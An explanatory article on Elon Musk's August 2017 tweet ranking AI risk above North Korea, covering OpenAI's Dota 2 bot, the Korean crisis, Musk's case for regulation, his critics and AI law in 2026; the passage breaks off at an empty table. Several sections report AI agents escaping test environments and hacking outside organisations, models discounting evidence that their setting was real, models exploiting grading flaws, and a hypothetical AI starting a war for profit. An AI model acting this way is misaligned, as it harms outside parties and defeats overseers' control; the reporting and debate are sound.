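# Elon Musk's August 2017 tweet that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea"

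## The Dota 2 match, the Korean crisis and the tweets of 11 August 2017

On the evening of Friday 11 August 2017 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that anyone not concerned about AI safety should be. He added, "Vastly more risk than North Korea." AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Earlier that evening a program from OpenAI, a research lab that Musk had co-founded, had beaten a well-known professional at the video game Dota 2 in front of a crowd in Seattle. That week the United States and North Korea were threatening to attack each other. Musk then called for governments to regulate AI, and over the next few days the press repeated the comparison, sometimes in words that changed it.

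### OpenAI in 2017

OpenAI was then a small nonprofit. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Musk launched it in December 2015, with Musk as co-chair of the board, according to counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed in a later lawsuit with Musk. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Musk pledged $1 billion but gave much less. Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's figures of under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors. OpenAI released them while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to play down his part, but even by its count he supplied up to a third of the money.

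The lab had 55 staff in July 2017, according to an email from Sutskever that OpenAI (2024) published during the same dispute.

### The match

Dota 2 is an online battle game from the publisher Valve. Two teams of five players control characters called "heroes", and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a structure in the other team's base. The game's world championship, The International, had a prize pool of over $24 million in 2017, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's AI bots crush the world's best Dota 2 game players* (2017).

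OpenAI's bot appeared there as a side attraction, playing one against one for no prize money. Its opponent was Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin of Ukraine, a former world champion and a crowd favourite. CNN described Dendi coming out in a hooded white robe, boxing the air, and then the bot, a machine the size of a pizza box, arriving draped in black silk with bodyguards. "OK, this guy is scary," Dendi said during play. He lost the first game badly, forfeited the second and refused to play a third, as GeekWire (2017) reported.

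CNN called the match a best-of-five, but OpenAI's same-day announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), describes it as a best-of-three. OpenAI ran the bot, so its account is the better one to follow. In a best-of-three, the first two losses would have settled the result, making the third game an extra.

### How the bot learned

The bot learned by self-play, which means it improved by playing against copies of itself. Brockman explained that it started out acting at random, with no knowledge of the game. Because its opponent was a copy, the opponent improved whenever the bot did, and the two were always evenly matched. Self-play produces better data as the player improves, whereas a program that learns from records of human games can only be as good as those records. The bot did not imitate human players or use tree search, the method of looking ahead through possible moves that chess programs rely on.

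OpenAI gave more detail five days later in *More on Dota 2* (2017). The bot received data about the heroes, the creeps (computer-controlled soldiers that march along the map) and the nearby terrain. It could move, attack or use an item, at a rate comparable to a human's. It earned rewards for winning and for simpler measures such as health and the number of creeps it finished off.

People also helped the bot. The team made a list of a few dozen sets of items it could buy, and trained its opening manoeuvre separately. On the Monday of the tournament, a professional named Pajkatt won a game against the bot by buying a magic wand unusually early, and the team added that purchase to the list. OpenAI called this sort of help "coaching", which is slightly at odds with its statement on the night that the bot had learned its skills "entirely via self-play".

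The bot improved strikingly fast. The table lists OpenAI's published results and each opponent's matchmaking rating, the game's measure of skill. About 58% of players have a rating below 3,000, and 99.99% are below 7,500.

| Date in 2017 | Opponent (rating) | Result for the bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early June | Tester (1,500) | Won |
| 30 June | Tester (3,000) | Winning most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester (7,500) | First win, barely |
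| 7 August | Blitz (6,200) | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt (8,500) | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C (8,900) | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy (10,000) | 10–0 |
| 10 August | SumaiL (8,300) | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi (7,300) | 2–0 |

In early June the bot was beating someone near the bottom of the player base, and about ten weeks later it was beating the best players in the world. The version that faced Dendi won 60% of its games against the version from the day before. Sutskever had told Musk on 12 June that the lab would solve the one-against-one game in a month, but it took two.

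OpenAI also announced that the bot had gone "undefeated" against top professionals that week. This was true of whole matches but not of single games. Pajkatt won a game, and SumaiL, after losing 6–0 to the newest bot, went 2–1 against the previous day's version. Arteezy and SumaiL, both rated higher than Dendi, had lost by wider margins in private. Dendi's game on stage, the only one the public saw, was probably the least informative test of the week.

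### What the match did not show

Dota 2 is normally played five against five. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* described how much the match's format simplified the game. Both sides played the same hero, Shadow Fiend, whose attacks depend on exact timing and placement, and the bot could play only this kind of game. The bot also received exact distances through a software interface, while a human has to judge them by eye.

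OpenAI answered that some real tournaments include one-against-one games, that it had not simplified the game for the AI, and that it had designed the interface to give the bot the same information a human can see. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI did not invent the one-against-one format, but that format was still much easier than the full game, and a bot can measure the same information more precisely than a human. The difference between the formats matters because Musk's claim that night that Dota 2 is far more complex than Go, which Morris (2017) repeated in *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer*, is about the full game, which the bot could not play.

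Players also found ways to beat it. OpenAI set the bot up at the tournament and let visitors try anything they liked, over more than 1,000 games. Three tricks worked:

- Lure the bot's creeps into a chase as they appear, again and again, until dozens of them are trailing around the map and the bot's tower falls.
- Buy two cheap items that make your hero faster than the bot's at the start, get an early kill and build on the lead.
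- Land three to five spells in quick succession at the first level, which took a very good player.

OpenAI already knew of this weakness. Sutskever had written to Musk on 12 July that opponents could exploit the bot "by playing weirdly". OpenAI thought it could patch each trick in the small game, but that the full game would need a system able to handle situations it had never met. The match showed how fast a program could become superhuman at one narrow task, but very little about how such a program would cope outside it.

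OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, played the five-a-side game and won two of three exhibition games against a human team in 2018, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?*. It later beat OG, the reigning world champions, at an event that Brockman opened with a speech (*OpenAI Five Finals Intro*).

### What Musk told OpenAI's founders

Musk helped arrange the match. Brockman reported after a meeting on 13 July that Musk had agreed to an announcement around The International and suggested that the bot play the best member of the winning team.

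Musk emailed Brockman, Sutskever and Altman at 9:17 on the evening of the match to ask whether they could meet or talk the next afternoon. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," he wrote. "This is the triggering event." OpenAI published the email in 2024 with one passage blacked out. An exhibit from the 2026 trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI appears to be the same invitation. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises it as a request from August 2017 to discuss the "next step", with an offer of the "haunted mansion" Musk had just bought near San Francisco.

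The email does not specify the next step. OpenAI interprets it as a move from nonprofit to for-profit, which suited its defence against Musk's lawsuit. The jury rejected the suit, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). But the July messages support OpenAI's interpretation. Musk had remarked that the nonprofit form might no longer be right, and when Brockman proposed a for-profit from 2018 on 21 July, Musk replied that he had "a tentative game plan". They were considering a for-profit because OpenAI needed money. Its work on Dota had shown that more computing power kept producing better play, "seemingly without limit" in the words of its court filing, and computing power on that scale would cost billions of dollars a year.

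So in private, on the night of the tweet, Musk treated the win as a reason for OpenAI to grow. The part of the email that OpenAI released does not mention danger. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, which supplied the computing power, wrote in an email quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* that he had a feeling the Dota work served Musk's interest in showing people why they should worry about AI. Horvitz was guessing from outside OpenAI, and his colleague Harry Shum guessed instead that Altman wanted to beat human champions because Google's lab DeepMind was doing so.

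### The Korean crisis

North Korea had carried out five nuclear tests since 2006. On 4 July 2017 it conducted its first announced test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, the Hwasong-14. In early August the American press reported an intelligence assessment that the country could now build a nuclear warhead small enough to fit on its missiles.

President Donald Trump responded on 8 August that further North Korean threats would be met with "fire, fury and frankly power, the likes of which ...". Within hours North Korea said it was considering attacking American bases on Guam, a US island territory in the western Pacific. On 10 August its state news agency said the plan was to launch four Hwasong-12 missiles in mid-August, which would fly for 17 minutes and 45 seconds and land in the sea 30 to 40 kilometres from the island. On 11 August, the day of the match, Trump tweeted that military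 solutions were "locked and loaded". Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, compared the standoff to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, said on 15 August that he was putting off the decision on Guam. When Musk tweeted, nobody outside Pyongyang could have known that Kim would delay it.

### The tweets

GeekWire printed Musk's tweets in order. He first wrote, "OpenAI first ever to defeat world's best players in competitive eSports." He added that Dota was "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go".

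Musk next thanked Microsoft for the use of its Azure cloud computing service, since the work had "required massive processing power". According to a trial document from his lawyers, he had personally telephoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to ask for cheaper computing for the Dota project. When Nadella sent congratulations on the day of the match, Musk promised to "make sure people know about Microsoft's help".

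Musk then wrote, "If you're not concerned about AI safety, you should be," followed by the sentence about North Korea. He attached a poster of a pensive woman with the line "In the end the machines will win". The poster is about gambling, not AI, as Sulleyman noted in *People are far more likely to be killed by artificial intelligence* (2017).

Musk then called for regulation, in between replies to other users. "Nobody likes being regulated," he wrote, but everything that endangers the public, including cars, planes, food and drugs, is regulated, and "AI should be too."

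Copies of these tweets on news sites are dated 12 August because of the time zone. Seattle in summer is seven hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so anything Musk posted there after 5 p.m. fell on the 12th in UTC. News reports therefore gave different dates. Live Science (2017) dated the tweet 11 August and Segarra (2017), in the Fortune article *Elon Musk*, placed it on Friday, while CNN placed it on Saturday. GeekWire, which covers Seattle, referred to "tonight's Twitter conversation" in its report on the match, which confirms that the local date was the 11th.

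### The headlines

Fortune's headline kept Musk's phrase, "Vastly More Risk Than North Korea". CNN dropped "vastly". Live Science wrote that Musk thought AI was a greater threat "to humanity" than North Korea, although the tweet does not mention humanity.

The Independent changed Musk's wording the most. Its headline on Sulleyman's article had Musk warning that people are "far more likely to be killed" by AI than by nuclear war with North Korea. Musk had written of "risk" and "North Korea", not of killing or nuclear war. The article itself was more careful and quoted the tweet in full, but it gave the bot's training time as two weeks, while OpenAI's record of the project begins on 1 March.

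The two rewritings make different claims. Averaged over everyone alive, a person's chance of dying in an event is the expected deaths (the event's probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill) divided by the world's population. The Independent's headline was therefore a claim about expected deaths. Live Science's wording is closer to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilization. A war that killed a million people would add much to expected deaths but almost nothing to existential risk. "Risk" can mean either, and Musk's tweet gave no probability, death toll or time period that would show which he meant.

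## What Musk meant and why he wanted AI regulated

Musk's sentence has at least three possible meanings. He could have meant that AI was more likely than North Korea to kill people soon, that AI could do more harm at its worst, or that AI was the larger existential risk.

Someone who expected a Korean war that autumn and no deaths from AI for decades would have to reject the claim about near-term deaths but could still accept the claim about existential risk. The claim about the worst case is the easiest to accept but the least useful, because it ignores probability. A large asteroid could also do more harm than North Korea, but that didn't make asteroids the more urgent concern in August 2017.

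### The tweets of 4 September

Musk returned to the comparison on 4 September, the day after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, and this time he named the kind of risk. In a tweet that Metro quoted, he wrote that North Korea "should be low on our list of concerns for civilizational existential risk" because it had "no entangling alliances" that would draw the world into war.

He worried more about a race between states. Vladimir Putin had just said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Musk commented, "It begins." *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (Gajanan, 2017) reproduces a tweet in which he named China, Russia and "soon all countries w strong computer science". He thought competition among them for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, and that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that striking first gave the best chance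 of winning. In another tweet, reported by KTLA, he wrote that governments would take AI from companies "at gunpoint, if necessary".

This is the existential reading almost word for word, but Musk wrote it three weeks after the original tweet and may have been refining a looser thought. Better evidence comes from July, when he told a meeting of US governors that AI was the biggest risk "we face as a civilization". He contrasted it with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which harm some people but do not destroy society. He probably still had that distinction in mind when he tweeted four weeks later. On the night of the tweet, however, he listed AI alongside cars, planes, food and drugs as one more danger to the public. That is evidence against the existential reading, but the reading still fits his words best.

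His reason for ranking North Korea low is weaker. China has had a mutual defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, and the United States has defence treaties with South Korea and Japan. Musk may have thought that China would stay out of a war, but he didn't argue that it would.

The September tweets also make the claim less exotic than it first looks. If the danger is that states go to war over AI, it doesn't require a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Governments only have to believe that AI will decide who wins.

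### The argument

Musk never set out his case in one place, but his talk to the governors and his tweets contain four premises:

- AI is improving fast.
- People may be unable to control a system much smarter than they are.
- The harm could be total.
- Rules made after such a disaster come too late.

He gave the talk, an on-stage interview, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. The Singju Post published the transcript as *The Future The World & Technology*. His evidence for fast progress was mostly about games. He said people had thought a computer would never beat the best human at Go, or would need another 20 years to do it, and then DeepMind's program AlphaGo "absolutely crushed" the world's best player. He added that robots could learn to walk "from nothing" within hours. The Dota bot's improvement over ten weeks would soon give him another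 example. These were all narrow skills, so they showed that progress could be quick and surprising, but not that it would extend to everything else.

Musk illustrated the problem of control with a hypothetical AI told to maximize the value of a share portfolio. It could buy defence stocks, bet against consumer stocks and start a war, perhaps by hacking an airline's routing server, sending an airliner over a war zone and tipping off the people below that an enemy aircraft was overhead. He had in mind the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine, but stressed that he was not suggesting an AI had done it. The AI in his example acts without malice, pursuing the goal its owner gave it by means the owner would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

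The story doesn't explain why the owner could not notice and stop it. Musk's answer seems to have been that the AI would be too clever. On 11 August he complained that the biggest obstacle to seeing the danger was people "so convinced of their own intelligence" that they couldn't imagine anyone outdoing them. That remark criticizes the doubters but gives no evidence about AI. Still, Musk only had to show a serious chance that things would go badly, not that people would certainly lose control. When another user brought up Iain M. Banks, whose novels feature benevolent superintelligent starships, Musk replied, "I sure hope so, but we can't take that for granted."

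This premise looks stronger in 2026 than it did in 2017. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 AI agents at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic got out of their testing environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. These four break-ins were far less serious than a war, but they happened at leading labs, with systems well short of superintelligence.

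Musk gave the least support to the premise that the harm could be total. He told the governors several times that AI was an existential risk, but his only detailed example ended in a war, and civilization has survived two world wars. He didn't describe the further step that would lead from war to collapse, such as a large nuclear exchange or an AI that people could never switch off afterwards.

Musk's most careful argument was for acting early. Normally, he said, "a bunch of bad things happen", the public protests, and after many years the government sets up an agency over the companies' objections. Many people died before cars were regulated this way, but society survived and could learn from their deaths. It could not do that if the first AI disaster destroyed it.

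Musk also explained why companies would not slow down by themselves. Each might prefer that everyone go slower, but a company that slows down alone will lose to a competitor that doesn't, and its shareholders will ask why it is falling behind. A regulator can make "all the teams in the game" pause at once. Musk knew this pressure firsthand because he co-chaired one of the teams and would soon urge it to take its "next step".

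The September tweets create a problem for this part of the case, because an American regulator can hold back every American company but has no power over China or Russia. In July Musk dismissed the worry that AI companies would move to China by pointing out that Boeing hadn't. He may be right about where companies go, but a rival state could still build its own AI. If national competition is the main danger, the remedy has to include an agreement between governments, and Musk did not ask the governors for one.

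### What he asked governments to do

Musk did not generally favour regulation. Earlier in the same talk he called regulations "immortal" and mocked old rules that had required someone to walk a hundred paces ahead of a car with a lantern. So his call for AI rules surprised Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona. Ducey said that if someone announced a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would want to ban it, and then there would be no natural gas. He asked what rules Musk wanted beyond "slow down".

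Musk answered that government should set up an ordinary regulatory agency, which would first gain "insight" into what AI developers were doing and then make rules to protect the public. Rindels, in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*, also reported that Musk wanted government to learn before acting. Musk repeated this view on a Tesla earnings call on 2 August, nine days before the tweet. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, quoted him as saying on the call that "Insight is different from oversight." He also denied wanting to stop AI development.

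Musk's proposal on the earnings call was milder than parts of his talk to the governors, where he also said regulators should make companies pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe to go on. That amounts to requiring a licence, much as an aviation authority certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers. An agency could start by gathering information and later require licences, but Musk never said what a developer would have to prove, and he answered only half of Ducey's question.

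### "Regulate weapons, not AI"

Reza Zadeh, founder of the AI company Matroid, replied to Musk's proposal on the night of 11 August. In the reply, which GeekWire printed, he wrote that AI alone would not endanger humans for the foreseeable future, though AI combined with weapons might. He concluded, "So, regulate weapons, not AI."

Zadeh's rule has a clear target, but a law confined to weapons would not have covered the break-ins of 2026, because the agents were general software with no weapon attached. A model needs much the same skill to find and fix a security hole as it does to break in, so a government cannot regulate the weapon here without regulating the AI. Those incidents do not contradict Zadeh's narrower claim that AI without weapons would not endanger human life.

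He and Musk agreed about actual weapons. Both signed the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), which appeared nine days later. The convention is a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The signatories were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and they included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. They feared that autonomous weapons would let wars grow larger and move faster than humans can comprehend, and that terrorists, despots or hackers would turn the weapons on civilians.

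As with the tweet, the headlines went further than the text. The signatories asked governments to "find a way to protect us all", and Morris (2017) points out in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* that the demand for a ban was in the accompanying press release. The letter shares Musk's premise about acting early (once this Pandora's box is open, the signatories wrote, "it will be hard to close"), but it doesn't mention superintelligence, so signing it did not mean endorsing the North Korea comparison. The UN's expert group was due to hold its first meeting on the subject on 21 August, but the UN cancelled it because a few states hadn't paid their dues. The cancellation lends some support to Musk's view that governments move slowly.

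In the other reply, a user agreed that dangerous things need regulating but asked how anyone could regulate something that "a lone hacker" might write at night in a garage. Musk answered that AI was far too complex for that and required a team of the world's best researchers and "massive computing resources".

He was right about training. In 2026 a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a regulator has few firms to watch. But he overlooked what can happen after training. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a user needs to run it. The lone hacker can download a capable model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. A government can inspect a model before the developer publishes it, but cannot recall the copies afterwards. For downloadable models, Musk's case for acting early is stronger than he made it, and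 his assurance about the garage is wrong.

### Etzioni's alternative

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published a rival plan in the New York Times on 2 September. The Community Voice, a Kansas newspaper, later reprinted it as *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Etzioni was one of several researchers who had criticized Musk's July talk to the governors, and he had opposed any new regulatory body in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Now he accepted that weapons, jobs and privacy were real concerns, though he still thought Musk was confusing science with science fiction. He argued that slowing AI down would only let China overtake, and that governments should regulate what AI does, such as how safely a car drives itself, because the field as a whole is too shapeless and fast-moving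 to define in law.

Etzioni wanted no weaponized AI and an "impregnable" off switch on every system. He then proposed three rules:

- An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, and "My A.I. did it" is no excuse.
- It must disclose that it is not human.
- It must not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit approval from the source.

These rules are much more concrete than anything Musk offered, and a legislature could have started drafting them that week. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought the privacy rule mattered most and would be the hardest to keep. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that the Times did not print, Hibbard (2017) objected that people will need AI to know all about them if they want its benefits.

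Etzioni and Musk disagree about how to control AI. Holding operators liable for what their AI does punishes harm after it happens, and the threat of punishment deters people well when the harm is a crash or a fraud. But liability does nothing about a disaster that leaves no functioning courts. Etzioni's off switch would help there, but he simply required it to be impregnable, and Musk doubted that anyone could build such a switch for a system smarter than its builders. Etzioni's plan is better if superintelligence is impossible or very distant, but otherwise it also needs something like Musk's regulator.

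### The law in late 2026

Etzioni's disclosure rule is now law in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots there have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

On the same day, the Commission gained powers close to what Musk had described to the governors. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can now get the kind of "insight" Musk described by demanding information from these companies and examining their models, and it can order them to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can restrict a model's access to the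 market, and its powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company can be fined just for refusing to hand over information.

The EU has postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

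The United States has no comparable federal law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In late September, Congress looked unlikely to pass anything on AI before the November elections beyond a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

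The summer's break-ins are the first big test of Europe's regulatory powers. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and was preparing formal investigations by early December. Stanciuc reported that these could open that month or slip to January. But the Act exempts research, and both labs' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, while some legal experts doubted that the law allowed this. If those experts are right, the Commission can act on a model once a company offers it to the public but has little power over one that does damage in the lab before then.

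## The critics' case and how the two risks compare

Most of the AI experts the press quoted against Musk in the summer of 2017 were responding to his July talk to the governors, not the North Korea tweet. Steven Finlay, who writes business guides to AI, addressed the comparison itself, and his objection is the strongest against it.

### Time horizon

Fortune published *We Should Be as Scared of Artificial Intelligence as Elon Musk Is* (Finlay and Cianciolo, 2017) on 18 August. In it, Finlay wrote that a nuclear conflict between North Korea and the United States "would cause millions to die". He thought AI would do nothing worse in the short term, because it was neither advanced enough nor embedded deeply enough in society.

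As his title suggests, Finlay did not dismiss Musk. He expected armed robots that would keep killing until they ran out of targets or ammunition, though he thought laws and careful design could guard against them. He was more afraid of a gradual, unplanned loss of control, in which software would take over decisions about loans, jobs, insurance and news until people could no longer leave the path it had set for them.

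Musk could accept all of this if he meant existential risk, as he most likely did. A distant danger can also deserve attention now if the precautions take decades. But he gave no dates, and he made the comparison in a week when people had good reason to worry about the next few days. Finlay's answer was the useful one for a family in Seoul deciding whether to leave that August.

### New threats and old ones

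François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher at Google, tweeted on 16 July that AI "makes a few existing threats worse". He added, "Unclear that it creates any new ones." Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reproduces the tweet.

Even if Chollet is right about this, the risk could still be large. Nuclear war is an old threat, but if AI doubled the chance of one, the extra expected deaths would be harm caused by AI. Musk's September worry about states fighting over AI was about this kind of risk. Chollet's point matters more for the remedy, since a government that fears AI-assisted war can try to prevent war as well as address AI itself.

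The break-ins of 2026 are harder to classify. Hacking is old, but these intrusions do look new, because nobody had told the AI agents to attack outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that its models, which had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

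### Expertise

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, posted a draft of his essay *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) on 9 August, two days before the tweet. The essay argued that AI was not an existential threat in the foreseeable future. The Irish Times contrasted it with the tweet on 17 August, in *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win*, and quoted Calo's remark that such warnings came "almost exclusively" from people like Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "who possess no formal training in the field".

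In the published version, Calo changed this to people who "lack work experience in the field" and named the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as one of a handful of experts who shared the worry. With that exception, the description was fair in 2017. One researcher quoted by Discover had surveyed 300 leading colleagues, and most thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away.

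That is not a fair description now. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who had suspected that the Dota project served Musk's warnings, also signed.

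The signatories made a weaker claim than Musk. They put the risk from AI in the same class as nuclear war, not vastly above it, and gave no probability.

Some experts have since gone further. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. At the same event, Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it.

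Calo also wrote that nothing in AI research pointed the way to modelling the full intelligence of even "a lower mammal". He doubted Bostrom's example of an AI that destroys the Earth to make paperclips, because he thought it unlikely that a system would be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity.

But skill at reaching a goal doesn't bring good judgement about whether the goal is worth the damage. The models in the 2026 break-ins were skilled enough to breach real systems, and they did so to complete a test exercise. This is a small example of the combination of skill and poor judgement that Calo doubted. The break-ins fall far short of outwitting humanity, but Calo allowed that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserved some attention.

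### Hype and distraction

Critics most often complained that Musk was exaggerating. Pedro Domingos, who teaches machine learning at the University of Washington, responded to the July talk with a one-word tweet, "sigh". Later that month, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a live broadcast that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on 25 July that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was "limited". *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) reported the exchange, along with Domingos's remark that he and others had tried without success to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI".

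John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI, joined the critics on 19 September (The Star, *Google's AI boss blasts Musk's scare tactics on machine takeover*, 2017). Without naming Musk, he told a San Francisco conference that the leap to worrying about superhuman intelligence was "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible". He said AI systems at the time were "not nearly as general purpose as a 4-year-old child" (Huddleston, *Google's AI Chief Is 'Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse'*, 2017).

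Giannandrea was right about AI systems in 2017. The Dota bot, for example, could play only one hero in a simplified game. But Musk was making a forecast, which the limits of those systems couldn't refute.

The better version of the complaint is that dwelling on superintelligence takes attention away from other problems. Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, accepted that a few people should think about superintelligence. But he objected that Musk's "megaphone" was distorting the public debate, according to Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*. Calo thought the strongest argument against dwelling on the apocalypse was that policymakers have limited attention and AI already raised problems of surveillance, bias and accountability. In Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*, he also found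 it odd to hear Musk talk about AI killing people when someone had died in a self-driving car that Musk's company built.

On 14 September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, Lennard called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" (*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, 2026). She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Her argument applies whether or not the executives believe what they say.

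In Europe, one worry has not crowded out the other. The EU's rule requiring chatbots to be identified as AI took effect on the same day as the Commission's powers over the most capable models. But the public's attention may be scarcer than legislators', and Lennard is mostly writing about the public.

Commercial motives are a poor guide to who is right about the danger of AI, because they could explain either position. In 2017 Zuckerberg and Giannandrea were running large AI businesses and played the danger down, while in 2026 the heads of large AI businesses are playing it up.

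### The chance and toll of a Korean war

Estimates of the chance of war in 2017 ranged from 5% to about 50%. Nearly all of those with a known date were made after North Korea's sixth nuclear test on 3 September, when the crisis was worse than on the night of the tweet.

At the low end, Stephen Walt of Harvard said in The National Interest's *Is America Headed toward War with North Korea?* that, if pressed, he would put the chance of war at "5 percent". A writer who had followed Korea for 35 years put it at 20 to 25%, up from about 5% until recently, in The Sydney Morning Herald's *Chances of Second Korean War Between 20 and 25 Percent* (2017). On 18 October, former CIA director John Brennan put it at up to 25%, the Washington Examiner (2017) reported. Gulf News' *Slouching towards war with North Korea* cites estimates of 40% from the Korea specialist Joel Wit and roughly even odds from Richard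 Haass, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations.

In late September, James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded NATO's forces, put the chance of "full-blown" nuclear war at 10% and the chance of a conventional exchange at a further 20 to 30%, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Nuclear Nightmares*. He said the nuclear figure had more than doubled in three months, which implies his estimate would have been under 5% in June. Few of these people said what period their odds covered, so they may not have been estimating the same thing.

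Estimates of the death toll vary even more. A Congressional Research Service report, quoted in Bangor Daily News' *New Korean conflict could kill 300,000 within days, report says* (2017), estimated that 30,000 to 300,000 people would die in the first days of a conventional war. Stavridis expected at least 500,000 to a million "casualties", a word that normally includes the wounded, but the Gazette's introduction reported this as "a million" deaths.

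These conventional figures now look too high. Anderson and Press (2025) modelled an artillery exchange and found that losses in Seoul would be a tenth to a hundredth of common estimates. South Korea's modern forces and civil defence account for much of the difference.

That correction does not help if the war goes nuclear. The November 2017 update of the Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* cites estimates that casualties could reach the millions if North Korea used nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The most detailed calculation is in 38 North's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo* (2017), which assumes that North Korea fires 25 warheads at the two cities and that 20, 50 or 80% of them detonate. At 15 to 25 kilotons, the yields analysts then attributed to North Korea's arsenal, between 400,000 and 2 million people would die. At possible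 thermonuclear yields, 1.3 to 3.8 million would die. The calculation is based on blast in Seoul and Tokyo, so it leaves out fallout and everyone killed in North Korea by the American response.

### Forecasts under the same definitions

A fair comparison needs forecasts of AI and nuclear risk that use the same definitions. The best set comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes.

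They forecast two outcomes. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would be about 800 million people. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar, writing with the institute, published these medians:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
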